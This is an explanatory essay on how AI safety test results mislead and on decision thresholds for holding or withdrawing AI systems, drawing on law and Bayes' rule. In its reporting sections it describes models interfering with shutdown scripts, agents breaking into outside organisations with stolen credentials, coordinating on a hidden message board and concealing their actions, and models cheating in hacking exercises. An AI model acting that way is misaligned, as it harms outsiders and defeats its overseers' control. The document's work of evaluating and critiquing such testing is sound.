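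Another dispute is over how clearly testers tell the model what to do. Palisade Research, an independent research group, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a script to shut them down. According to Chin, OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with one.

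Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that unclear instructions explained much of this result. The model had a task to finish, and nobody had told it that being shut down took priority. The fall from 79 to 7 supports this explanation. An assessor who used the first figure to predict o3's behaviour under a clear instruction would have made a forecast about 11 times too high.

Palisade responded in October 2025 with tests whose instructions put shutdown above everything else. Most models resisted less, but xAI's Grok 4 still interfered in about 90% of runs, which is hard to attribute to unclear wording. The models also resisted more when Palisade told them they would never run again. Chin reports that Palisade doubted whether current models could plan well enough to preserve themselves meaningfully. The tests are therefore better evidence that some models put finishing a task above an order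 to stop than that they want to survive.

A test result obtained under unclear instructions is still relevant, because people give unclear instructions in real work. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran hacking tests in which agents had live internet access, but did not tell them explicitly how they could use it. According to OpenAI, some agents went beyond what the testers had intended, and the institute said the missing instruction may have contributed. An assessor needs to know how often the behaviour occurs under clear instructions and under unclear ones, and to have some idea of which kind the model will receive.

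Researchers can also ask people whether a scenario is believable. For *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) wrote 904 test scenarios and had people rate 100 of them, with five raters for each. The rated scenarios averaged 4.10 out of 5 for overall realism. Plausibility had the lowest average, 3.86, which they attribute to scenarios they deliberately designed as attacks. A model may still identify a scenario as a test even when people find it realistic, so these ratings cannot replace measurements of evaluation awareness.

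### Testing the model without the rest of the system

Customers use a model together with instructions, tools, filters and human oversight, all of which affect what it does. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write this as:

B = f(M, S, C)

A deployed AI system's behaviour depends on the model's weights, the software and instructions around the model, and the setting, including the system's users and their tasks. A test of the model alone cannot establish how the system will behave unless the other two factors stay fixed or make no difference. For example, two hospitals might use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's allergies and current medicines first. The second system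 will give more cautious answers, and no test of the weights could reveal the difference.

Vishwarupe and colleagues examined 16 benchmarks and found that none measured whether a system helps its users check its answers. They also collected 180 transcripts from three models, each tested under four sets of instructions. An instruction to support checking raised one model to the top score and had no measurable effect on another. An assessor therefore cannot assume that a safeguard that works with one model will work as well with another.

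Testing a model without the instructions it normally runs with can overstate how dangerous it is. OpenAI placed its models in realistic workplace software and counted unwanted outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. It then gave them a policy that said when to stop and ask the user for approval. The policy cut the rate of unwanted outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Customers get the policy by default, so a test without it would have greatly overstated the danger from Sol as they use it.

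UK AISI's simulated test of Astra raises the same problem in a more serious setting. The testers gave the model a hard hacking exercise in which previous attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. In the earlier results OpenAI published at Astra's launch, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%).

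The 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol come from results UK AISI published later, on 28 September. Astra's rates range from 0.4% to 29.2%, so no single number describes its tendency to attack outsiders.

Misunderstanding does not explain everything Astra did. In a group of runs especially likely to lead to violations, Astra always considered in its reasoning what the exercise allowed. It often asked the user for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after only automated replies (27%). In some of those cases, it had recognised that the replies were automated.

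These results are most useful for predicting what will happen in a developer's own hacking tests, where the safeguards may be off and a mistake may leave internet access open. In those conditions, even the 12% rate would justify strict isolation. They are much less useful for predicting what Astra will do for customers, who will seldom give it such a task and who use it with OpenAI's safeguards on.

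Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly judges the targets to be fake, the results are much weaker evidence that it would attack real systems. But the institute noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before doing things they weren't allowed to do. A model that attacks only targets it believes are fake can still do real damage if it is wrong.

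### From a dangerous skill to a dangerous result

A model may pass a test of dangerous knowledge without helping anyone do anything dangerous. This matters most in biology, where a person still has to do difficult work by hand. Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution against weapons misuse, and OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025.

A model passes Anthropic's current threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Automated tests measure only what the model can produce, not what people would achieve with its help. Anthropic acknowledged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it was hard to be fully confident whether a model passed the threshold. Opus 5 matched Claude Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and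 slightly exceeded it on some, yet Anthropic judged from other evidence that Mythos 5 was the stronger model in this field.

Hong and colleagues reported a more direct test in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with help from AI models or with only ordinary internet access. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, which was the main measure, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. People who assumed that good answers from a model would make novices competent in the laboratory would have expected the AI group to do much better.

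But very few people in either group succeeded. The percentages match 4 successes among 77 people and 5 among 76. A standard 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates therefore runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. The trial could have produced this result even if the AI models had nearly tripled the chance of success, or cut it to about a fifth. It is good evidence against a dramatic improvement, such as most novices succeeding, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

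The trial also used models from mid-2025. Anthropic had already assumed, as a precaution, that some earlier models had reached the threshold for helping people with basic training, and it describes Opus 5 as broadly more capable than those models. A newer model might guide novices past the mistakes that stopped them in the trial, but researchers would have to repeat the trial with current models to find out, because higher test scores alone cannot show this. Anthropic includes such trials among its sources of evidence but says it may skip them for models that are not the most capable available.

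Results for novices are also weak evidence about experts. A novice may fail because they lack practical skill, which is hard to learn from text, while an expert who already has that skill may need help with only one missing idea. Anthropic has a separate threshold for this danger, which a model reaches if it could replace the scarce specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 had not reached it.

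The trial gives an assessor reason to lower the estimate of how much the models under the 2025 restrictions helped beginners, and to distrust any forecast that predicts a finished weapon from a written test alone. It does not prove that the restrictions were false alarms, because Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the danger, and a small trial with novices cannot rule it out either.

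### The intrusions of 2026

Between July and September 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, Anthropic's models breached three organisations, Meta's Muse breached one company and Google's Gemini breached three companies. These incidents can be used to check what the developers had previously said about their models.

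When outsiders suffer an intrusion, the developer may have been wrong about the model or about the barriers around it:

P(intrusion) = P(agent can reach outsiders) × P(it attacks, given that it can) × P(attack succeeds)

Suppose a model attacks outsiders in 1% of the runs in which it can reach them, and its developer believes one run in 10,000 has an internet connection. The developer would expect one attack in a million runs. If a wrong setting opens the connection in one run in ten, there will be about 1,000 attacks instead, even though the developer was right about how often the model attacks when it can reach outsiders.

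On 24 July, six days before it disclosed the intrusions, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misaligned behaviour as "very low" in its report on Opus 5. Its monitoring of internal use had caught occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service. These attempts made up less than 0.01% of the model's monitored responses, comparable to Mythos 5's rate.

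Anthropic then found three intrusions in 141,006 cybersecurity runs, or about one in 47,000. The models responsible were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding that had left test systems connected to the internet. The misunderstanding was with Irregular, a firm that helped with the tests.

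The "very low" rating concerned catastrophic risk and a different model, so the intrusions do not refute it. Anthropic had also given fair warning about Mythos 5, reporting before the disclosures that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its activations indicated it was aware of breaking the rules. The company's main error was believing that the test systems were isolated. Meta also blamed a wrong setting in tests by Irregular, so an error by one contractor can undermine several developers' predictions at once.

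OpenAI's prediction was less complete. Its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, Forkast reports, described the model running a destructive clean-up on three virtual machines the user had not named and using stored credentials without authorisation. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents similarly used stolen credentials, but they also coordinated through a hidden message board and worked together to conceal what they had done. The system card's examples from a single model would not have led a reader to expect this coordination.

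OpenAI has since begun to test for such coordination. On problems similar to those behind the breach, Sol speculated about contacting other agents in 43% of sampled runs, and Astra in under 4%. OpenAI's containment also failed, but here the two errors are connected, because a more capable model can find more ways through a barrier that its developer thought was sound. The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. An assessor who estimates how well containment will hold without considering the model's skill will underestimate the danger.

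In May, Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems by simple methods. It guessed passwords in one case and found passwords and credentials in a public repository in the other two. A forecast based only on advanced hacking skills would have missed these intrusions, because almost any capable agent could have carried them out. Google disclosed them only in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, so an assessor who relied on public incident reports during the summer would have undercounted the incidents.

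UK AISI's July tests give some idea of how models behave when they are deliberately given internet access. UK AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 actions that went beyond the limits of the tests. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run. The 19 actions occurred in 10 runs, so Mythos 5 seems to have broken the limits in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%).

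These rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's one in 47,000, because the tasks differed and the institute counted a wider range of actions. But the gap suggests that Anthropic's low figure reflects how seldom its models had both a reason and an opportunity to attack outsiders, rather than how likely a model with both is to attack.

Other evidence indicated that testers could not rely on models to respect unenforced limits. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke the rules of hacking exercises in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. Most of this was cheating within the exercise, but a tester who expects a model to break rules in about one run in ten should not rely on a written rule to keep it off the internet.

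Each of these errors biases a prediction in a particular direction and has its own warning sign.

| Error | Direction | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises the test | Usually a miss; a false alarm if it misbehaves because it thinks nothing is real | It mentions testing much more often in the test than in real use |
| The scenario removes every harmless option | False alarm | The rate falls sharply when testers restore a harmless option or weaken the goal |
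| Instructions in the test are clearer or vaguer than in real use | A miss if clearer; a false alarm if vaguer | One added sentence changes the rate several times over |
| The developer has trained against the scenario | Miss | The model scores near zero on a well-known test but still misbehaves in new ones |
| The test leaves out safeguards, or gives the model fewer tools than real users will | A false alarm without the safeguards; a miss without the tools | The tested set-up does not match the product |
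| The assessor treats a skill as if it were the harm | False alarm | Nobody has tested whether people can complete the whole task with the model's help |
| The developer assumes that containment works | Miss | Nobody has tried to reach the internet from inside the test system |

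## How probable the danger must be before acting

How probable the danger must be to justify a restriction depends on how much people would lose if a safe model were restricted and how much they would lose if a dangerous one were not. Suppose a developer has tested a model and, after allowing for the ways the tests could mislead, puts the chance that it is dangerous at 15%. A delay of a few weeks might seem an easy choice, while withdrawing the model permanently might seem excessive.

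### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that a system is dangerous. F is the loss from a false alarm (restricting a harmless system), and M is the loss from a miss (leaving a dangerous one alone). Leaving the system alone has an expected loss of pM, and restricting it has an expected loss of (1 − p)F. Restriction is the better choice when:

pM > (1 − p)F, which gives p > F/(F + M)

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the action threshold, the probability of danger above which a given restriction does more good than harm. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. It is 50% if a miss is as bad as a false alarm, and 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad.

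*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives the same formula for deciding whether to keep a donated kidney in the normal allocation sequence. The threshold is 1/(1 + β), where β is the harm of wrongly taking a kidney out of the sequence divided by the harm of wrongly keeping it in. If β is 0.5, keeping the kidney in requires a probability of at least two-thirds.

In an invented example, leaving a dangerous AI system alone causes a loss of 100. Briefly holding a harmless system causes a loss of 1, and permanently withdrawing it causes a loss of 30. A hold is then justified if the probability that the system is dangerous is above 1/101, or about 1%, and withdrawal is justified if it is above 30/130, or about 23%. A developer who thinks the probability is 15% should hold the system but not withdraw it.

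M should include only the harm that the restriction would prevent. If the hold stopped only half of the harm, because staff could still use the system internally, M would be 50 and the threshold would rise to about 2%. The 23% figure also comes from comparing withdrawal with doing nothing, although a developer can usually do something milder. Suppose a hold prevents 60 of the 100 and withdrawal prevents all of it. Compared with the hold, withdrawal then prevents 40 more in harm if the system is dangerous, and causes 29 more in losses if it is harmless. The developer should prefer withdrawal only if p exceeds 29/69, or 42%.

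In their published rules, developers seldom specify how probable a danger must be before they will act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a rule from xAI, which said it might temporarily shut a system down if running it would "materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophic event". The word "unjustifiably" implies that the company would weigh the losses, but the quoted rule does not give a probability that would be enough. xAI did set a limit on test results, accepting a model for release if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, mainly about biology and chemistry. To turn that limit into a threshold for action, somebody would have to estimate how likely a model with that score is to cause harm, and how much harm it would cause.

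*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that developers should base their limits for misuse on expected harm (pM). It proposes a minimum threshold for hacking but acknowledges that the numbers are very uncertain. For biological weapons, a key input is missing, namely experts' estimates of how much a model would help at each stage of the work.

### The same rule in court

Judges face a similar choice when somebody asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that restricts one side of a dispute until a trial can establish who is right. The judge has to act on incomplete evidence, and either decision may turn out to be wrong. The US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which hears appeals from three Midwestern states, put the choice into a formula. According to Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, a judge should grant the injunction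 only if:

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and Hd is the harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. They correspond to p, M and F, respectively. To get the injunction, a plaintiff with a 40% chance of winning would have to face at least one and a half times as much harm as the defendant.

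In the case, a maker of surgical staplers had tried to end its contract with a distributor. The distributor held unsold staplers worth between $10 million and $30 million, and the maker was too close to bankruptcy to pay damages later. The court upheld the injunction even though it might push the maker into bankruptcy.

Both harms in the formula are irreparable, meaning that a payment after the trial could not make up for them. This distinction is useful for AI systems too, because a developer can recover some of the income it loses during a hold, but nobody can recall instructions for a weapon once a model has given them out. The distributor had to post a $5 million bond to compensate the maker if the injunction proved mistaken. A similar arrangement for AI could reduce the developer's loss from a false alarm, though somebody would have to pay for it.

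In dissent, Judge Swygert objected that nobody could put numbers on the probability or the harms, and pointed out that the majority had never tried. He feared that the formula would give judges a false sense of security. Posner had conceded that such factors usually cannot be quantified, and wrote that the formula was "not offered as a new legal standard".

In the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, a concurring judge described the approach as dictum, a remark that does not bind later courts, and wrote that the traditional tests still applied. By 2020, according to the Chicago Bar Association's *There Is a Better Than Negligible Chance* (2020), plaintiffs in that circuit first had to show that they were likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm that ordinary legal remedies could not address. Judges weighed the harms, on a sliding scale, only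 after plaintiffs had shown both.

Swygert was right that the formula cannot supply its own inputs, but rough bounds on them are often enough. If a miss would be at least ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is at most about 9%. Someone who is confident of that ratio, and that the danger is at least 20% likely, can justify a restriction without an exact figure for either.

### What a failed test implies

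A developer also needs to get from a test result to a value of p. Suppose that in the invented example, 10 of every 1,000 systems are dangerous, a base rate of 1%. The test catches 90% of the dangerous systems and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 systems, it would give these results on average:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
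| Share that are dangerous | 15% | 0.1% | 1% |

It is easy to assume that a flagged system is 90% likely to be dangerous, because the test catches 90% of dangerous systems. The true figure is 15%, because there are so many more harmless systems that even a small error rate produces most of the flags. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

P(dangerous, given a flag) = sb / [sb + f(1 − b)]

Here b is the base rate, s is the share of dangerous systems that the test flags, and f is the share of harmless ones that it flags.

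The flag justifies a hold, which requires at least a 1% probability that the system is dangerous, but not withdrawal, which requires 23%. A system that passes the test has only a 0.1% probability of being dangerous, so the developer can leave it alone. Most of the holds are unnecessary, but the test is worth running because it reduces the total loss. Holding only the flagged systems leads to a loss of 49.5 from needless holds and 100 from the one dangerous system that passes, or about 150 in total. The loss would be 990 if the developer held every system and 1,000 if it held none.

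Test results can look much more reliable in an experiment than they would in practice, because researchers include a much higher proportion of dangerous cases. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors looked for deliberate sabotage in records of AI research. They flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged cases and 17 of 49 honest ones, so 64% of their flags were correct. If only 1% of cases involved sabotage and the auditors flagged sabotaged and honest cases at the same rates, 1.6% of their flags would be correct. The study presents this as an illustration, not a forecast, because the auditors had been told to start from a 50% chance of sabotage and might flag fewer cases if they expected it to be rare.

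The same problem arises when a state considers locking people up because a test predicts that they will kill. *On the Justifications for Civil Commitment* (Livermore, Malmquist and Meehl, 1968) imagines a test that is 95% accurate for both killers and harmless people, in a population where one person in 1,000 will kill. Among 100,000 people, the test would flag 95 of the 100 killers and 4,995 people who would never kill anyone. The paper concludes that nobody could justify confining everyone the test flagged.

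The threshold formula would allow confinement if failing to confine a killer were more than about 53 times as bad as confining a harmless person. Livermore and his co-authors appealed instead to the principle that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. If that principle is read as a statement about losses, confining a harmless person is at least ten times as bad as failing to confine a killer, which puts the threshold at 91% or more. Confining a person is a far greater wrong than delaying a product, so a probability too low to justify confinement may still justify holding back an AI system, unless the system has a claim comparable to a person's.

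### When a second test agrees

A developer who gets one flag will usually want another test. In the invented example, a second test with the same error rates would again flag about 8.1 of the 9 dangerous systems and about 2.5 of the 49.5 harmless ones. A system flagged twice would then have a 77% probability of being dangerous. That is enough for withdrawal, even where the developer could use a hold instead.

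The calculation assumes that the tests err independently. A harmless system wrongly flagged by the first test must be no more likely than other harmless systems to be flagged by the second, and the same must hold for dangerous systems that the first test misses. Tests of a single model rarely meet this condition. If both tests use similarly vague instructions, a harmless model that misreads them in one will probably misread them in the other. If the same AI model grades both, it may make the same mistake twice. A dangerous model that recognises one test may also recognise the other, so passing both can be weaker evidence of safety than the calculation implies.

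Suppose the second test still flags 90% of the dangerous systems but also flags half of the harmless ones that the first test flagged. A system flagged twice then has a 25% probability of being dangerous, rather than 77%. That is just above the 23% threshold for withdrawal but below the 42% needed to prefer withdrawal to a partly effective hold. If the second test reproduces the first result, the probability stays at 15%.

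*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) mathematically models a person and an AI system judging the same case. The more closely their errors are correlated, the less often one can correct the other's mistakes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI safety testing, recommends that people who test a model repeatedly report how far their attempts depend on one another. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether ten flags amount to ten pieces of evidence or one. A developer can learn more from a second test by changing whatever could have caused a false flag in the first, such as the scenario, the grader or the people who wrote the instructions.

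A hold can still be justified after a system passes a second test. A system that failed one test and then passed an independent one would have a 1.9% chance of being dangerous, which is still above the threshold for a hold.

### Weaker tests and larger losses

Suppose the test wrongly flags 30% of harmless systems instead of 5%. It then flags 297 harmless systems and 9 dangerous ones, so a flagged system is only 3% likely to be dangerous. That is still above 1%, so the developer should hold all 306 systems, even though 297 of the holds are needless. The total loss is 397, which is more than twice the loss with the better test but much less than the loss from holding every system or none.

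This conclusion depends on holds causing little loss. If a hold caused a loss of 4 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 3.8% and the flag would no longer justify one. With the better test, a flag would justify any hold that caused a loss of up to 18. A developer with an unreliable test therefore has good reason to prefer brief, limited restrictions.

When the possible loss is larger, the test result may no longer affect the decision. If M is 10,000 and F is 1, the threshold falls to about 0.01%. A system that passes the original test still has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, ten times the threshold, so the developer should hold it whether it passes or fails. A pass would justify release only if the test caught more than 99% of dangerous systems.

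It is hard to show that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous systems. By the 3/n rule, evaluators would need to try it on about 300 systems they already knew to be dangerous, without missing one, to have 95% confidence. They could build dangerous systems to test it on, but the test might catch those more easily than ones that arise in practice.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses the same reasoning to calculate how many clean tests a model needs before release. In its example, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe. If an unsafe model fails once in 100 uses, the regulator needs at least 915 clean tests. The minimum rises to 9,204 if it fails once in 1,000 uses, and to 92,097 if it fails once in 10,000.

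These figures are for comparing an unsafe model with a safe one that still fails half as often. If safe models never failed, about half as many tests would be enough. According to the paper, current practice could comfortably manage the smallest of the three numbers of tests, but not the largest. For rarer failures, the regulator would have to rely on other evidence or on safeguards that reduce the harm a failure could cause.

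### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

The threshold approaches zero as the possible loss grows relative to the loss from holding the system. If someone claims that a system might cause a loss a billion times greater than the loss from holding it, the formula justifies a hold at any probability above one in a billion. Almost anyone can imagine a catastrophe that they could not rule out at that level. The formula would then justify holding every system indefinitely, and whoever proposed the most extreme scenario would prevail in every dispute.

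Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of forecasts of AI catastrophe, note that some people count all the humans who might ever live among the losses from extinction, which makes preventing it everyone's top priority however unlikely it is. In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward or punishment should outweigh every earthly consideration. Even if future generations are not counted, a 1% chance of killing billions of people has an expected death toll in the tens of millions.

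One weakness of this reasoning is that restrictions can also have remote and terrible consequences. A hold might let a less careful rival take the lead, or delay a tool that would have prevented a different disaster. If q is the probability that restricting the system leads to a catastrophe of the same size, restriction is worthwhile when:

pM > (1 − p)F + qM

When M is enormous, F hardly matters, and the choice depends on whether p is greater than q. If both are guesses of around one in a billion, nobody knows which is larger, and knowing the size of the catastrophe doesn't help. The formula is therefore useful for catastrophic risks only when there is evidence that a restriction would lower the risk overall. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states must act on the risk of extinction although nobody agrees how likely it is, but its case lacks this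 evidence.

Another response is to set a minimum probability that no amount of possible harm can override. The Seventh Circuit has used such a minimum, requiring a "better than negligible" chance of winning even when the harms weighed heavily in the plaintiff's favour. But a minimum can increase the expected loss. If M is 10,000 and F is 1, a developer that ignores any probability of danger below 1% will leave alone a system with a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, accepting an expected loss of 50 to avoid a loss of about 1.

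A minimum probability for acting makes more sense when the probability is a guess than when it has been measured. If a model has attempted a serious attack in 5 of 50,000 realistic tests, its developer should take that rate of one in 10,000 seriously. The same figure should carry much less weight if it is a guess that means "very unlikely, but who knows".

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

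Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI, not only the tiny ones, are too unreliable to guide public policy, because no accepted method could justify them. An insurer can predict accidents from the records of similar drivers, but there is no comparable record of AI systems ending civilisation. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with counts of small impacts, but nobody has a theory of that kind for AI. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which differs enormously from person to person.

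In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers close to zero.

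A good forecasting record would not show whose estimate of the danger to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Under a common scoring rule, it would still take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better.

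They also argue, on grounds of legitimacy, that governments in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, those who want to restrict AI must justify their probabilities, and those who oppose restrictions do not have the same burden.

A regulator who refuses to estimate the probability of danger must still decide whether to restrict the system. If failing to stop a dangerous system is 100 times as bad as needlessly restricting a safe one, leaving the system alone makes sense only if the danger is less than about 1% likely, and restricting it makes sense only if the danger is more likely than that.

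When a law doesn't state how probable the danger must be, the threshold can escape scrutiny, as it has with laws that confine sex offenders after their sentences. Supporters say these laws apply only to people "highly likely" to offend again. Janus and Meehl (1997), in *Assessing the Legal Standard for Predictions of Dangerousness*, set out to find the probabilities at which courts actually confined people. The legal scholar Fredrick Vars later calculated the minimum probability that could justify confinement, using assumptions that favoured the government. Only one of the 20 US jurisdictions with such laws required anything close to that minimum, according to Vars's abstract, which Blackman (2012) reproduces in *From Fredrick Vars*.

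Aryeh Englander argued in a comment on the AI Snake Oil essay that if the probabilities are as uncertain as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, they cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. They had written that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a claim about probabilities. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply from a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that numerical forecasts let people check who has been right. This is true of forecasts about AI progress, but a forecaster can still greatly exaggerate very rare risks without hurting their score.

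These replies show that every policy implies a threshold, but not that anyone's estimate of extinction risk is reliable. A made-up number can make a weak case for restriction look stronger than it is. The argument for putting the burden of proof on those who want restrictions is strongest for lasting government bans based on such estimates alone.

The objection that forecasts are too unreliable to act on is much weaker when a developer is deciding whether to delay its own model. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies with private decisions. They also think AI milestones, such as scores on particular tests, are easier to predict than extinction. A forecast of how often a model will lie about its tools is closer to those milestones, because the developer can check it by counting the failures within weeks of release.

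Sometimes the disagreement about probability does not affect the decision. A risk-modelling researcher, commenting on the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's blog, argued that the probability of catastrophe matters only in relation to specific decisions, so analysts should first work out the thresholds for those decisions. At the experts' median of 3%, a measure that would remove the whole risk of extinction is worthwhile if extinction is more than 32 times as bad as the measure's drawbacks. At the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, extinction must be more than 262 times as bad. Most people would put the ratio far above both figures, so the two medians would lead to the same decision. The dispute would then be about whether any real measure removes that much risk without creating another.

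### Deciding with a range

The least certain number in the invented example is the base rate. Nobody has a reliable count of how many advanced AI systems are dangerous, and the answer depends on which systems belong in the comparison. A developer might compare a new hacking model with all recent models, or only with those that can find and exploit unknown flaws. Suppose it can say only that the base rate lies somewhere between 0.1% and 5%. With the original test, the results are:

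| Base rate | Danger if flagged | Danger if passed | Best choice for a flagged system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% | Hold |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% | Hold |
| 5% | 49% | 0.6% | Withdrawal also beats doing nothing |

Holding a flagged system is worthwhile at every base rate in the range, and a system that passes never reaches the 1% threshold. For these decisions, the developer needs to know only that at least about one system in 1,800 is dangerous. Below that rate, a flag does not justify a hold. Withdrawal is better than doing nothing only if the base rate is above about 1.6%. The range extends well to either side of that figure, so the decision to withdraw depends on where in the range the base rate falls.

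Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend that governments choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates. But they also want those policies to be helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. That rules out any restriction whose only benefit is to reduce the risk, even a hold that causes little disruption. Englander's comment suggests that a policy should also be helpful if the risk is high.

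When a range includes the threshold, a developer could average the possible base rates. If it considers 0.1%, 1% and 5% equally likely, the average is 2%, and a flagged system is 27% likely to be dangerous. At that probability, withdrawing the system is better than doing nothing, although the middle estimate of 1% gave only 15%. Bates warns in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that averages mislead when estimates of catastrophic risk span several orders of magnitude, because a few high values can dominate them.

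For a single decision with known losses, the average is still the right number to use, since expected loss rises in proportion to the probability. But the average is only as reliable as the highest estimate. If the developer lowered that estimate from 5% to 3%, the probability that a flagged system is dangerous would fall to 20%, and withdrawal would no longer be justified. Before withdrawing the system for good, the developer should check whether any evidence supports the high estimate, and can hold the system in the meantime.

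## Acting now or waiting for evidence

A developer that is unsure about a system can leave it running or pause it until more evidence arrives. People call both waiting, but leaving the system running exposes users and outsiders to any harm it causes, while pausing it burdens the developer and its customers.

In a hypothetical example, a new system has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it brings a benefit of 20 if it is harmless and causes harm of 100 if it is dangerous. Holding back the release causes a loss of 2 in either case.

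| Choice | If harmless (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20 | −100 | 8 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold, learn the truth, then decide | 18 | −2 | 16 |
| Hold, learn nothing, then release | 18 | −102 | 6 |

If a developer delays release and learns whether the system is dangerous, the delay is worth twice as much as immediate release, because the developer keeps most of the benefit and avoids the harm. If the developer learns nothing, delaying is worse than releasing immediately. A developer who is unsure whether a delay will settle the question should still delay when the chance is above 20%, because learning the answer is worth 10 and the delay reduces the value by 2.

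New information has no value here unless it could change the decision. Suppose the developer uses the hold to run a poor test, which flags half of dangerous systems and 30% of harmless ones. A flagged system is then about 16% likely to be dangerous. The threshold formula makes release worthwhile in this example as long as the probability of danger is below about 17%, so the developer would release the system whether it passed or failed. The hold is therefore worth 6, the same as without the test.

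The exact probability of danger also matters less when the developer can learn more from a hold. A hold that reveals whether the system is dangerous is the best choice for any probability between 2% and 90%. If a hold would teach the developer nothing, the developer should release the system when the probability is below 17% and never release it when the probability is higher. Two people who agree on the probability of danger can therefore disagree about what to do if they expect to learn different amounts from a hold.

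Leaving the system running may also reveal the truth, but some of the harm may happen first. If x is the share of the harm that occurs before the developer notices and withdraws the system, then:

value of releasing and watching = 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100x = 18 − 10x

If a tenth of the harm occurs first, the value of watching comes to 17, slightly better than a hold. If half occurs first, it comes to 13. The two kinds of waiting are equally good when this share, x, is 20%. For false reports about tools, x is small because a developer can count them within weeks of release and correct the fault. When a model gives somebody working instructions for a weapon, most of the harm may follow from that one reply, so a hold is better than watching.

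### Choices that cannot be undone

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They considered whether to develop a natural area whose future value is unknown. People who preserve the area this year can still build on it next year with better information, but they cannot restore it once they have built. Arrow and Fisher showed that people who ignore this difference will build too readily, even if they are not risk-averse. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

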